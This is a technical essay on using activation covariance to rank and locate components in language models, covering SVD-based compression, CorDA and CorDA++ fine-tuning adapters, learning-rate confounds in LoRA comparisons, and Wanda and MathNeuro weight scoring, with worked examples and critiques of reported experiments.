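Several methods for compressing language models use the same procedure with a different matrix in place of C. They compute a matrix S from the activations, apply SVD to WS, and then multiply by S⁻¹. ASVD (activation-aware SVD) uses a diagonal S based on the average absolute activation of each channel. Whitening methods such as SVD-LLM use an S for which SSᵀ = C. They are called whitening methods because S⁻¹X has the identity matrix as its covariance, so it has equal variance in every direction. Plain SVD uses S = I, and CorDA uses S = C.

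If the aim is to keep k components and change the layer's outputs on the sample as little as possible, we can work out the best choice. Let W′ be the reduced matrix and ‖·‖² the sum of squared entries. The error over all tokens is

‖(W − W′)X‖² = trace[(W − W′)C(W − W′)ᵀ] = ‖(W − W′)C^½‖²

where C^½ has the same eigenvectors as C and the square roots of its eigenvalues. The task is now to find the matrix of rank k that is closest to WC^½. By a classical result, the Eckart–Young theorem, this is the sum of the first k terms in the SVD of WC^½. Multiplying it by the inverse of C^½ gives W′, and the error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Any S with SSᵀ = C leads to the same W′, because the error depends on S only through SSᵀ. Whitening is therefore optimal by this criterion.

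CorDA minimises ‖(W − W′)C‖² rather than the output error, because the first k terms in the SVD of WC are the closest rank-k match to WC. The two errors would be equal if the activations had covariance C² instead of C. If activations are ten times as long along one direction as along another, the longer direction counts 100 times as much in the true output error and 10,000 times as much in CorDA's.

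A layer with three channels is enough to show that the methods differ. Let W be diagonal with entries 1, 8 and 9, and let C be diagonal with entries 100, 4 and 1. A channel's output energy is its squared weight times its entry in C.

| Channel | Output energy | Singular value in W | In WC^½ | In WC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 256 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

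Plain SVD ranks channel 3 first, and keeping only that channel loses 81 per cent of the total energy of 437. WC^½ ranks channel 2 first, and keeping only that one loses 41 per cent. WC ranks channel 1 first and loses 77 per cent, which is only slightly better than plain SVD, even though plain SVD ignores the sample. I chose these numbers to make the methods disagree, and in many layers they will agree on much of the ranking.

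ASVD would also pick channel 2 here, provided that each channel's average absolute value is proportional to its root mean square. It works less well when channels are correlated. Suppose two channels always carry the same value, and a weight matrix has rows (3, −3) and (1, 1). The first output is always zero, and the second is twice the shared value. Plain SVD ranks the row (3, −3) first because its entries are larger, and ASVD does the same because it scales both channels equally. Whitening and CorDA rank (1, 1) first because they use the off-diagonal entries of C.

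The derivation also shows that the mean should not be subtracted for compression, because dropping a component removes any constant output it produced, and the error has to include that loss. When locating a task, however, a constant shared by all text is a nuisance, and CorDA makes the problem worse by giving extra weight to large directions.

### Removing a quarter of the components

Yang and colleagues' perplexity experiment on LLaMA-2-7B also tests the ranking. They decomposed each matrix with plain SVD, ASVD and CorDA's method, and removed between 16 and 1,024 of the lowest-ranked components. Each matrix has at most 4,096 components, so 1,024 is at least a quarter of them. Removing even that many saves no memory, because the remaining 3,072 components of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix take 25.2 million numbers to store, compared with 16.8 million for the matrix itself.

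Perplexity on WikiText-2, by number of components removed from each matrix:

| Method | 0 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 5.47 | 6.32 | 18.03 | 25.42 | 73.92 |
| ASVD, 256 WikiText samples | 5.47 | 6.08 | 8.71 | 12.37 | 20.34 |
| WC, 256 Penn Treebank samples | 5.47 | 5.49 | 5.57 | 6.25 | 8.69 |
| WC, 32 WikiText samples | 5.47 | 5.48 | 5.52 | 5.79 | 6.62 |
| WC, 256 WikiText samples | 5.47 | 5.48 | 5.50 | 5.69 | 6.35 |

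Perplexity on the Penn Treebank:

| Method | 0 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 20.82 | 35.25 | 55.47 | 98.60 | 763.44 |
| ASVD, 256 Penn Treebank samples | 20.84 | 33.42 | 35.36 | 51.28 | 93.42 |
| WC, 256 WikiText samples | 20.34 | 20.34 | 20.59 | 22.94 | 29.69 |
| WC, 32 Penn Treebank samples | 20.75 | 20.75 | 20.83 | 21.17 | 22.68 |
| WC, 256 Penn Treebank samples | 20.88 | 20.88 | 20.91 | 21.14 | 22.28 |

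Using activations clearly improves on plain SVD, even when they come from a different kind of text than the test set. The comparisons here use log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token. With 1,024 components removed, WikiText samples lower the log-perplexity on WikiText-2 by 2.45 relative to plain SVD, and Penn Treebank samples lower it by 2.14, or 87 per cent as much. On the Penn Treebank, the matching samples lower it by 3.53 and WikiText samples by 3.25, or 92 per cent as much. Most of what C contributes is therefore common to encyclopedia articles and newspaper text.

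Even with matching samples, ASVD scored 20.34 on WikiText-2, far worse than WC's 8.69 with mismatched samples. How a method used the activations mattered more here than which text they came from.

These percentages are high partly because plain SVD is such a poor baseline. The text used to compute C matters a good deal when the comparison is with the intact model instead. Removing 1,024 components raises the log-perplexity on WikiText-2 by 0.15 when C comes from WikiText and by 0.46, about three times as much, when it comes from the Penn Treebank. On the Penn Treebank, the increase is nearly six times as large with WikiText samples as with Penn Treebank samples. So the ranking of components has a large general part and a smaller part that depends on the text.

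A component's high rank under a task's C is weak evidence that the component is specific to that task, because most of the same components would probably rank high under another C. The useful information is in the differences between the two rankings. The two corpora share a task, so a more direct test would rank components once with mathematics problems and once with trivia questions, remove the lowest-ranked components in each ranking, and measure accuracy on both tasks.

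Small differences in these tables are weak evidence. The intact model's perplexity on the Penn Treebank should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 20.34 to 20.88, a wider spread than the gap between using 32 and 256 Penn Treebank samples. Yang and colleagues also did not test WC^½, so we can't tell from the experiment whether CorDA's extra weight on large directions helps or hurts.

### Choosing samples and ranks in CorDA++

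CorDA++, the improved method in Yang and colleagues' 2025 follow-up, chooses a sample for each layer and lets the number of selected components vary between layers. It makes both choices using a score for how compactly the decomposition concentrates a layer's function in its leading components.

The score starts from a bound on how much truncation can change the output. Dropping the last r components changes the weights by ΔW and the output for a token x by ΔWx. The absolute changes across the d output channels add up to at most √d times the length of ΔWx. That length is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the largest singular value of X, which equals √λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of C.

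ΔW itself is the discarded part of WC multiplied by C⁻¹. The discarded part has a largest singular value of σ_drop, the highest among the dropped components. C⁻¹ can stretch a vector by at most 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of C. Putting these together,

largest shift ≤ π(C) · σ_drop, with π(C) = √(d·λ_max) / λ_min

To choose a sample, Yang and colleagues draw five batches of 256 items by default and compute for each layer and batch

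log π(C) · (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_R) / σ₁

They keep the batch with the lowest score for each layer, so different layers may use different batches. The sum is small when a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

Rank allocation begins by setting aside one component in every layer. Each layer's score is log π(C) times the singular value of the last component set aside, divided by the sum of the singular values that precede it. The layer with the lowest score loses one more component, and the process repeats until the parameter count fits the budget. In plots of perplexity against compression, allocating ranks this way raised perplexity less than removing the same number of components from every layer, and choosing the samples as well reduced the increase further.

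However, the bound is very loose. In the three-channel example, WC has singular values 100, 32 and 9, and dropping the last component gives a bound of √(3·100) · 9, or about 156. The actual shift cannot exceed 9, because the squares of channel 3 sum to 1 over the whole sample. The bound is much larger because it combines the largest activation, which is in channel 1, with the largest stretch by C⁻¹, which is in channel 3, although no input has both.

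λ_min causes a more serious problem. When there are fewer distinct tokens than channels, λ_min is the λ that the diagonal correction added, so the score depends on how often the numerical rule doubled its coefficient. If log π(C) is 12.2, one more doubling lowers it by about log 2, or 0.7, which cuts this factor by 6 per cent without adding any information about the task. The doubling also raises the small singular values of WC somewhat, so the score can rise or fall overall.

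The score also depends on the amount of text. If one batch has ten times as many tokens as another batch of the same kind of text, its C is ten times as large and its π(C) is smaller by a factor of √10. The ratio of singular values stays the same, so the longer batch gets a lower score. Dividing C by the number of tokens would remove this effect, but the definition does not include that step.

Even a reliable measure of compactness would not measure task specificity. Yang and colleagues point out that the singular values of WC fall off much faster than those of plain SVD or ASVD, and they see this as an advantage for compacting task-specific abilities. But a steep decline can come entirely from the activations, including outliers that every task shares. If W only rotates its input, for example, all its singular values are 1, and the singular values of WC are the eigenvalues of C. A batch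 in which the first token dominates C could score well on compactness just because of that token. Decomposing a random matrix with the same C would show how much of the decline depends on the trained weights.

### Small singular values and activation directions

A component with a small singular value can still add a lot to the output if the activations along its direction are large. This could explain why removing only the 16 smallest components from each matrix with plain SVD raises the Penn Treebank perplexity from 20.82 to 35.25.

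Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for such directions in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They used random matrix theory, which predicts the range of singular values for a large matrix of independent random entries. Weights are random before training, so singular values above or below this range suggest that the layer has learned something in the corresponding directions. To check this, they compared the input singular vectors of each weight matrix with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, this time after subtracting the mean. For each singular vector, they took the largest dot product with any eigenvector.

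In the up projection of BERT's block 10, singular values lay outside the predicted range at both ends, and the overlap there exceeded 0.5. Two unrelated sets of directions in 768 dimensions would give a maximum of about 0.12. Pythia's up and down projections had the same pattern in block 10. In Llama, the gate, up, key and value projections showed overlap at the small singular values, while the down projection showed very little. The attention output projections of Pythia and Llama had neither unusual singular values nor notable overlap.

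Pythia's large singular directions began to align with the activations within 1,000 training steps, but the smallest ones did so only in the later phases of pre-training. Staats and colleagues report that removing small singular values raises perplexity, and that removing them after fine-tuning significantly harms performance on the new task. They conclude that fine-tuning refines the model mainly in the directions with small singular values.

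If an input singular vector of W with singular value σ is exactly an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue μ, then the SVD of WC contains the same pair of input and output directions, with singular value σμ. Context-oriented SVD therefore keeps the component but can change its position in the ordering by singular value, as in the three-channel example. Where W and C are not aligned in this way, multiplying by C creates components that the SVD of W does not contain.

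However, the overlap measure takes the best-matching eigenvector whatever its eigenvalue, so a high overlap may involve a direction in which activations hardly vary. Staats and colleagues also computed the covariance from WikiText or BookCorpus, a collection of books, so their result concerns directions in general text. A singular vector that has a small singular value and aligns with one of these directions may serve every task rather than one in particular.

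### Comparing attention heads on the data they receive

Activation weighting can also help compare two parts of a model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether several attention heads that attend to the previous token, all in one layer of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, carry the same information forward. A head's value and output projections together form a matrix W_OV, which determines what the head takes from the residual stream and what it adds back. If two heads' matrices were similar only along directions where the activations never vary, the similarity would be irrelevant.

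They therefore centred the activations, found their principal axes, expressed W_OV in those axes, and scaled each column by the singular value of the activations along the corresponding axis. Apart from the choice of coordinates, the result is WC^½ with a centred C, which is the same weighting that minimises output error. For each head they then formed one matrix for the directions it reads and another for those it writes, and compared heads using the cosine measure that Chang and Bergen used for covariances.

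The value of this comparison depends on the baseline. For random heads of width 128 in a stream of width 768, without data weighting, Bushnaq and colleagues derive an expected similarity of

128 / (768 + 128 + 1) ≈ 0.143

and a simulation with 1,000 pairs of random matrices agrees. With data weighting there is no formula, so they ran the simulation again with the actual activations' scaling. This matters because the scaling alone makes unrelated matrices look alike. If one direction is much larger than all the others, almost any two matrices will mostly read that direction once we weight them by the data, and their similarity will be close to 1.

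For the heads involved in previous-token attention, the subspaces they read from were about as similar to each other as those of random matrices, or slightly less similar, while the subspaces they wrote to were about as similar as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak and only tentatively suggest that the heads carry different information. Without the simulated baseline, the same similarity scores could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the heads share a function.

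For a second behaviour, attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, they computed the weighting only from the 16 per cent of tokens where a particular component of the key projection mattered to the output. Again the heads read from rather different subspaces but wrote to somewhat more similar ones than random matrices would. Selecting tokens in this way could also make a task's C more specific, since C otherwise weights the words of an instruction equally with the tokens where the model computes the answer, but it requires knowing beforehand which tokens those are.

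### Adding the effect on the output

Every decomposition so far measures either a layer's input activations or its output. But later layers may barely use a large output or depend heavily on a small one. The main method in Bushnaq and colleagues' paper accounts for this by training on the model's predictions. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one components, trained so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any given input and its predictions stay nearly the same when the others are partly or wholly removed. The training includes removals chosen to damage the predictions most. Unlike SVD, the method allows more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

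One of the resulting components, in a query projection, shows why activation size can mislead. It had large activations on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but its estimated importance to the model's predictions was high mainly when words such as "it" or "there" came before the verb, and usually low after "she" or "they". A query affects the output only if an earlier token has a matching key, and the two key components that interacted most strongly with this one were active on "it" and "there". The covariance at the query projection's input includes the verbs in both situations but doesn't measure whether the query matches a key.

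Training such a decomposition takes more compute than an SVD and gives less repeatable results. The best-matching rank-one components from two runs with different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training.

A cheaper approach keeps SVD but adds gradients. FWSVD, a compression method that Yang and colleagues cite, uses Fisher information, which is built from squared gradients of the model's log-probabilities. The general idea follows from the earlier derivation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at one token. A small change ΔW in the weights shifts the layer's output by ΔWx, and changes the loss by approximately gᵀΔWx. Such changes can be positive at one token and negative at another, so curvature methods average their squares. If g and x are statistically independent, and tokens do not interact, the average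 is

‖G^½ ΔW C^½‖² / N

where G is the average of ggᵀ, the gradient covariance, and N is the number of tokens. When the gradients come from answers sampled from the model's own predictions, this quantity estimates the curvature of the loss: how sharply the loss rises as the weights move along ΔW. By the same argument as before, the matrix of rank k that minimises it comes from the SVD of G^½WC^½. Without G, this is whitening.

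Gradients can reverse the ranking. In the three-channel example, suppose G is diagonal with entries 1, 0.01 and 4, so the loss is very sensitive to output 3 and barely sensitive to output 2. Multiplying the output energies of 100, 256 and 81 by these entries gives 100, 2.56 and 324. Channel 3 now ranks first and channel 2 last, although channel 2 produces the largest output.

The estimate holds only for small changes, and removing a quarter of a layer's components is a large one. It also misses backups, because removing one of two components that do the same job may barely change the loss. Computing C requires only the questions, but computing G also requires choosing a target answer and which of its tokens the loss covers. This choice helps locate a task, because one can compute the loss on the answer alone and leave out the template. A component that every task needs will also have a large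 effect on this task's loss, so a curvature-weighted ranking still requires a comparison task before it can support a claim that a component is specific to this task.

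## Testing the selected components by freezing or training them

Yang and colleagues designed CorDA for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model on a new task, and they tested it in two ways. In the freezing test, they ranked components with question-answering data, kept the top ones fixed while the model learned mathematics, and checked how well it still answered questions. In the training test, they ranked components with mathematics data, trained the top ones, and checked how well the model learned mathematics.

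### Adapters built from components

Both tests build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, called an adapter:

W* = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 128, a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 1 million numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before.

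CorDA instead takes r of the layer's own components out of W and makes them the adapter. If U, Σ and V hold the singular vectors and singular values of those components in the decomposition of WC, then

B = U√Σ and A = √Σ VᵀC⁻¹

and the remainder, W − BA, stays fixed. In the freezing test, C comes from 256 NQ Open questions and the adapter consists of the components with the smallest singular values. In the training test, C comes from mathematics problems with their solutions and the adapter consists of the components with the largest.

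If the top components for question answering are specific to it, freezing them should protect question answering in general, and do so better than freezing components ranked using unrelated text. Likewise, training the top components for mathematics should work better than training components ranked using other data or no data.

Freezing components does not guarantee that the model keeps what they store. LoRA freezes every original weight, including any that store facts, but the model still forgets because the adapter adds its own output to that of the frozen weights. CorDA differs from LoRA in the adapter's starting values, and training can then move A and B anywhere, including into directions that the frozen components use. With r = 128, the frozen part contains 3,968 of the 4,096 components in a square layer, so a good result would not locate question answering in a small part of the model.

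### Question answering after training on mathematics

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs. WebQS is a third set of short factual questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Every row after the first two uses an adapter made from the lowest-ranked components.

| Method | Data for C | TriviaQA | NQ Open | WebQS | GSM8K |
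|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 52.51 | 14.99 | 5.86 | – |
| LoRA | – | 44.17 | 1.91 | 6.64 | 42.68 |
| Plain SVD | none | 39.94 | 4.21 | 6.25 | 43.29 |
| CorDA | WikiText-2 | 42.93 | 7.20 | 6.40 | 42.99 |
| CorDA | TriviaQA | 44.59 | 8.86 | 7.53 | 44.81 |
| CorDA | NQ Open | 44.30 | 9.36 | 7.14 | 44.58 |
| CorDA++ | NQ Open | 46.37 | 12.02 | 7.13 | 45.13 |

On NQ Open, the dataset used to compute C, CorDA kept 9.36 of the original 14.99 points and LoRA kept 1.91. CorDA also learned slightly more mathematics, so learning less does not explain why it forgot less. But on TriviaQA, CorDA and LoRA differed by 0.13 points, which is less than the variation between runs. If the frozen components served factual recall in general, freezing them should have preserved more of the TriviaQA score too.

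The scores may reflect phrasing as well as knowledge, because all three benchmarks count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer. WebQS scores rose after mathematics training under every method, although the mathematics problems presumably taught the model few of the facts that WebQS tests. Plain SVD, which uses no data, did better than LoRA on NQ Open but worse on TriviaQA. Some of LoRA's collapse on NQ Open could therefore be a change in phrasing, with the facts still in the weights. Checking whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the model's response would help to distinguish a change in phrasing from a loss of knowledge.

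The rows with different sources for C are the best control in either paper. CorDA's advantage over LoRA on NQ Open is 7.45 points. Plain SVD, which uses no data, provides 2.30 of these and encyclopedia text adds 2.99, so about 71 per cent of the advantage needs no questions. TriviaQA questions add another 1.66, and the last 0.50 requires NQ Open itself. The 1.66 points may come from question answering, or from the format of short, isolated questions that TriviaQA shares with NQ Open. Computing C from short questions on something other than facts, such as requests for code, would show how much the format contributes.

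The advantage on NQ Open also varies with the model and with the new task:

| Model | Before training | LoRA | CorDA | Share of LoRA's loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 14.99 | 1.91 | 9.36 | 57% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 23.63 | 16.26 | 19.86 | 49% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 13.41 | 8.75 | 9.61 | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.85 | 9.28 | 10.17 | 25% |

On the two newer models, the gain is less than one point, both because LoRA did less damage and because CorDA prevented a smaller share of it. When LLaMA-2-7B was trained on code instead of mathematics, CorDA scored 2.42 points higher than LoRA on NQ Open and 1.40 points lower on TriviaQA. When the model was trained on general instructions, CorDA scored higher on both, by 4.15 and 2.88 points.

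The evidence from CorDA++, the follow-up by Yang and colleagues, is somewhat stronger. Letting the number of trained components vary between layers raised the NQ Open score after mathematics training from 9.36 to 10.34. Choosing among several samples for C then raised it to 12.02, and the TriviaQA score was 2.20 points above LoRA's. They repeated the comparison of data sources only for the original method, so we don't know how much of this improvement depends on question-answering data. On LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the advantage over LoRA on NQ Open was still only 1.10 and 1.21 points.

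### Keeping the adapter away from old inputs

KORE, the fine-tuning method of Jiang and colleagues, restricts what training can change. It finds the r eigenvectors of C with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the directions along which the old tasks' activations are smallest, and projects W onto them. It takes A and B from the SVD of the projected matrix, then freezes A and trains only B. AX is close to zero for the old tasks' inputs X, so the change in the layer's output on those inputs, (B* − B)AX, stays close to zero however B changes.

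This guarantee doesn't depend on knowing which weights perform the old tasks, because KORE picks its directions from C alone and uses W only afterwards. If every layer's outputs stay the same on the old inputs, the old abilities survive wherever they are. A successful result therefore shows that the new training avoided the old tasks' inputs, but not whether an ability is in one layer or in all of them.

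Jiang and colleagues taught LLaVA-1.5 new facts about news and entities and then averaged its scores on 12 older benchmarks. The original model scored 46.74. After training, it scored 35.78 without the constraint and 40.00 with it, but the constraint also lowered its score on the new facts from 38.82 to 35.96. When A could also change, the model averaged 38.92 on the old benchmarks, so the starting position accounts for about three quarters of the benefit and freezing A for the rest. Replay, which includes old examples in training, did better on the old benchmarks (43.00) but much worse on the new facts (14.67).

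They also varied the source of C. The default is a mixture of visual tasks, and four further runs each took 256 items from a single benchmark. Changes are in points relative to the default:

| Source of C | Change on that benchmark | Second benchmark for the same skill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (general) | +7.17 | MMBench | +1.81 |
| OCRVQA (reading text in pictures) | +2.64 | SEEDBench2_Plus | −1.67 |
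| MathVista (mathematics) | +1.40 | MathVision | −0.12 |
| HallusionBench (false claims about pictures) | +2.36 | POPE | −0.53 |

Scores rose on every benchmark when C was computed from items in that same benchmark, but they rose on the second benchmark for the same skill in only one case out of four. This pattern is hard to reconcile with C capturing a skill and fits better with C capturing a dataset. The MME score also rose by 5.47 points when C came from HallusionBench. Both benchmarks consist of yes-or-no questions, so the format may explain the gain, but POPE has the same format and its score did not rise.

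Jiang and colleagues report that these specific sources also raised the overall average, from 40.00 to between 41.86 and 43.03. The gain came from MIA-Bench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and MMDU, which uses conversations about several pictures. MIA-Bench rose by at least 18 points and MMDU by at least 9 with every source. The average over the other ten benchmarks changed by between −0.96 and +0.38 points.

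### Learning mathematics with different adapters

The training test needs a comparison with PiSSA, an earlier method that also makes the adapter from the top r components but takes them from the plain SVD of W and uses no task data to choose them. On GSM8K, with LLaMA-2-7B, LoRA scored 42.68, PiSSA 51.48 and CorDA 53.90, so PiSSA achieved 78 per cent of CorDA's gain over LoRA (8.80 of 11.22 points). On the other four benchmarks, which cover harder mathematics, code and instructions, PiSSA's share of the gain ranged from 58 to 88 per cent.

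CorDA++ raised the GSM8K score to 55.03. In larger and newer models, PiSSA's gain was 66 per cent of CorDA++'s on LLaMA-2-13B, 89 per cent on LLaMA-3-8B and 51 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, where CorDA++ gained only 1.5 points.

CorDA's remaining 2.42-point lead over PiSSA on GSM8K is larger than the variation between runs. The lead may come from using mathematics data, or from weighting by activations regardless of which text produced them. Yang and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by training the top components ranked with encyclopedia text, but they did not. In this test, they only compared two collections of instructions as sources, which gave scores of 5.15 and 5.06 out of 10 on instruction following. The similar scores suggest that the choice of sample matters little, but both collections belong to the same kind of task.

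### One learning rate for every method

All of these methods ran with one learning rate, 0.00002, which Yang and colleagues adopted from the PiSSA experiments. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the same value has different effects on different adapters. A small step changes the product BA by approximately

ΔB·A + B·ΔA

In LoRA, B starts at zero, so the second term is absent at first. In PiSSA and CorDA, B starts with the square roots of the largest singular values, so both terms contribute. With the AdamW optimiser, step size depends mostly on the learning rate and little on the size of the gradient, so AdamW does not cancel this difference.

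In CorDA, C grows with the amount of text. Multiplying C by 4 doubles B and halves A while leaving BA the same, so a longer sample would change how the adapter trains even if the directions were exactly the same.

LoRA+, which differs from LoRA only in giving A and B different learning rates, provides an early sign that this matters. In the follow-up's comparison, it scored 47.84 on GSM8K, almost halfway from LoRA's score to CorDA's. With the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits, CorDA's training loss fell about 3.5 times as fast as that of the equivalent form of LoRA, but a larger effective learning rate could have the same effect.

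In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by comparing LoRA with nine variants, including PiSSA, on four models and four kinds of task. They searched for the best learning rate for each method. The mathematics experiments used the same training collection as CorDA, and the models included LLaMA-2-7B and 13B. With tuned rates, the peak results of all ten methods were within 1 to 2 per cent of one another. On a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, they were within 0.84 per cent. PiSSA's best rate on that model was about a tenth of LoRA's, so a rate that suits PiSSA may be far too low for LoRA.

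They attribute this to the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so the best learning rate should be roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. They measured a much larger λ for PiSSA than for LoRA. They also surveyed 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate.

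Lee and colleagues did not test CorDA, so its advantage might survive tuning the learning rate. They did test LoRA-GA, which uses task data to build the adapter from the gradient of the task's loss. LoRA-GA beat LoRA by 7.79 points on GSM8K in Yang and colleagues' comparison at a single learning rate, but it had no consistent advantage when Lee and colleagues tuned the rates.

The ranking can also change in the other direction. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compares PiSSA with DoRA, a variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, on seven image-classification tasks. PiSSA's average was 1.60 points below DoRA's at the lowest of three learning rates, 3.41 points below at the middle one, and 6.27 points below at the highest.

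Yang and colleagues' own results with RoBERTa on six language-understanding tasks are consistent with this. In the first paper, which trained for three epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.00004, CorDA averaged 83.38 and LoRA 79.43. The follow-up trained for 40 to 100 epochs at rates about ten times as high. CorDA++ averaged 86.5, LoRA averaged 85.2 in results taken from other publications, and PiSSA scored 84.4, below LoRA. CorDA's lead over LoRA shrank from 3.95 to 1.3 points even though the method had improved. The rank and the choice of trained layers also changed, so the learning rate is only one possible cause.

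### What fine-tuning can show about location

If a LoRA adapter that starts from random directions can learn mathematics about as well as one that starts from selected components, then a high score after training is weak evidence that the model used those components for mathematics before. Training changes the components, and the ones that are easiest to change are not necessarily the ones the model was already using. The outlier channels that Rudman and colleagues studied are a similar case, because fine-tuning used largely the same few channels for five different tasks.

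The freezing test is more informative because it measures an ability that the model already had. It shows that C contains some information about which weight changes will damage performance on a dataset, and the advantage of TriviaQA questions over encyclopedia text suggests that a little of this information may concern question answering. The learning rate also affects this test, since smaller weight changes usually cause less forgetting. A fair comparison would use several learning rates for each method and measure how much question-answering ability remains at the same level of mathematical performance.

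Testing specificity would also require protecting two abilities in turn. One could train a model on mathematics twice, once with C from factual questions and once with C from code, and measure factual recall and coding after each run. The directions in C would be at least partly specific if factual recall were better preserved with C from factual questions and coding with C from code, including on datasets that were not used to compute C. Finding the weights responsible for either ability would still require ablation in the original model.

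## Scoring weights and neurons and subtracting what other tasks use

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran that kind of ablation in *Math Neurosurgery*. Their method, MathNeuro, scores every weight on mathematics and on a comparison task, then selects the weights that rank high only on mathematics. When they set those weights to zero, the models could no longer solve mathematics problems, while performance on other tasks fell about as much as it did when they zeroed random weights. Of the evidence considered so far, this comes closest to showing that a statistic computed on a task's inputs can be used to find weights that are both necessary for the task and specific to it. How strongly the result supports that conclusion depends on what the score measures and on the choice of comparison task.

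### The Wanda score

MathNeuro takes its score from Wanda, a method for pruning, which means setting weights to zero to make a model cheaper to run. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score the weight W_ij, which connects input channel j to output i, as

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where X_j is row j of the activation matrix. The norm ‖X_j‖ is the length of that row, and its square is the diagonal entry C_jj of the activation covariance, so

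S_ij = |W_ij| · √C_jj

Wanda's score measures exactly how much removing one weight changes the layer's output. Removing W_ij alone changes output i at token t by W_ij times the value of channel j at that token. The squares of these changes, summed over tokens, equal W_ij²·C_jj, which is the score squared.

It uses only the diagonal of C, which for a layer of 4,096 channels means 4,096 numbers out of 8.4 million distinct entries. The rest matter as soon as two weights go at once. Removing W_ij and W_ik together gives a squared error of

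W_ij²·C_jj + W_ik²·C_kk + 2·W_ij·W_ik·C_jk

and Wanda leaves out the last term. Like ASVD, it therefore gives high scores to two weights that cancel each other out. It can also err in the other direction: if two channels always carry the same value and both weights are 3, removing both causes twice the error that the two scores imply.

SparseGPT, an earlier pruning method, keeps the correlations. Its score is W_ij² divided by entry (j, j) of C⁻¹, after a small addition to the diagonal of C. This measures the error that remains after the other weights in the row have adjusted to compensate for the removed weight, so a channel that duplicates another scores close to zero. Sun and colleagues show that deleting the off-diagonal entries of C turns this formula into the square of Wanda's. For pruning, this simplification reduces performance only slightly. With half of its weights removed, LLaMA-7B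 averaged 54.21 per cent on seven tasks under Wanda and 54.94 under SparseGPT, compared with 59.99 for the intact model and 46.94 when the smallest weights were removed regardless of activations.

Wanda's formula is less convenient for locating a task because it captures only one task-dependent number per channel. Dividing a weight's score on mathematics by its score on reading cancels |W_ij| and leaves the ratio of the channel's two norms, which is the same for every weight attached to that channel. A weight 20 times the typical size will therefore rank near the top for mathematics, history and computer code, unless its channel has almost no activation on one of them. An outlier channel has the same effect on a whole column of weights.

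### Taking the set difference

MathNeuro deals with this by subtraction. For each task, it computes the Wanda score of every attention and MLP weight on each prompt and adds up the scores. In each layer, it lists the top K per cent of weights for mathematics and the top K per cent for the comparison task. It then keeps the weights that are only on the mathematics list.

For example, a layer might have two outputs and three input channels, A, B and C. The channels have norms of 10, 6 and 2 on mathematics, and 10, 3 and 5 on reading.

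| Weight | Size | Mathematics score | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to output 1 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| B to output 1 | 9 | 54 | 27 |
| C to output 1 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| A to output 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B to output 2 | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| C to output 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The top half of the mathematics list contains both of channel B's weights and the weight from A to output 1. The top half of the reading list contains the three weights to output 1. The filter therefore selects only the weight from B to output 2. The weight from B to output 1 scores more than twice as high on mathematics as the selected weight, and both score twice as high on mathematics as on reading, but the filter rejects it because it is large enough to make the reading list as well. If we take the top third of each list instead, the filter selects only the weight from B to output 1.

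This isn't a peculiarity of the example. Let a and b be a channel's summed norms on mathematics and on the comparison task, and let s and t be the lowest scores that make the two lists. MathNeuro selects a weight W from this channel when

s/a ≤ |W| < t/b

The selected weights of a channel thus lie in a band of sizes. If s and t are equal and the channel is 10 per cent larger on mathematics, the top of the band is 10 per cent above the bottom. A weight can count as specific to mathematics because its channel is much larger on mathematics, or because its channel is slightly larger and the weight is near the cut-off. One could make the cut-off matter less by dividing each score by its threshold and ranking weights by the difference. In the example, this puts the larger of B's two weights first whether K is a half or a third.

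### Removing the selected weights

Christ and colleagues tested five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B, and three versions of Llama 3. They computed the mathematics scores from 500 GSM8K problems and the comparison scores from 500 items of either RACE, a reading-comprehension test, or MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They repeated each experiment five times with new samples. They also tried eight values of K from 0.01 to 15 per cent and reported the value that worked best for each model, which was 15 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 1 per cent for the 8-billion one.

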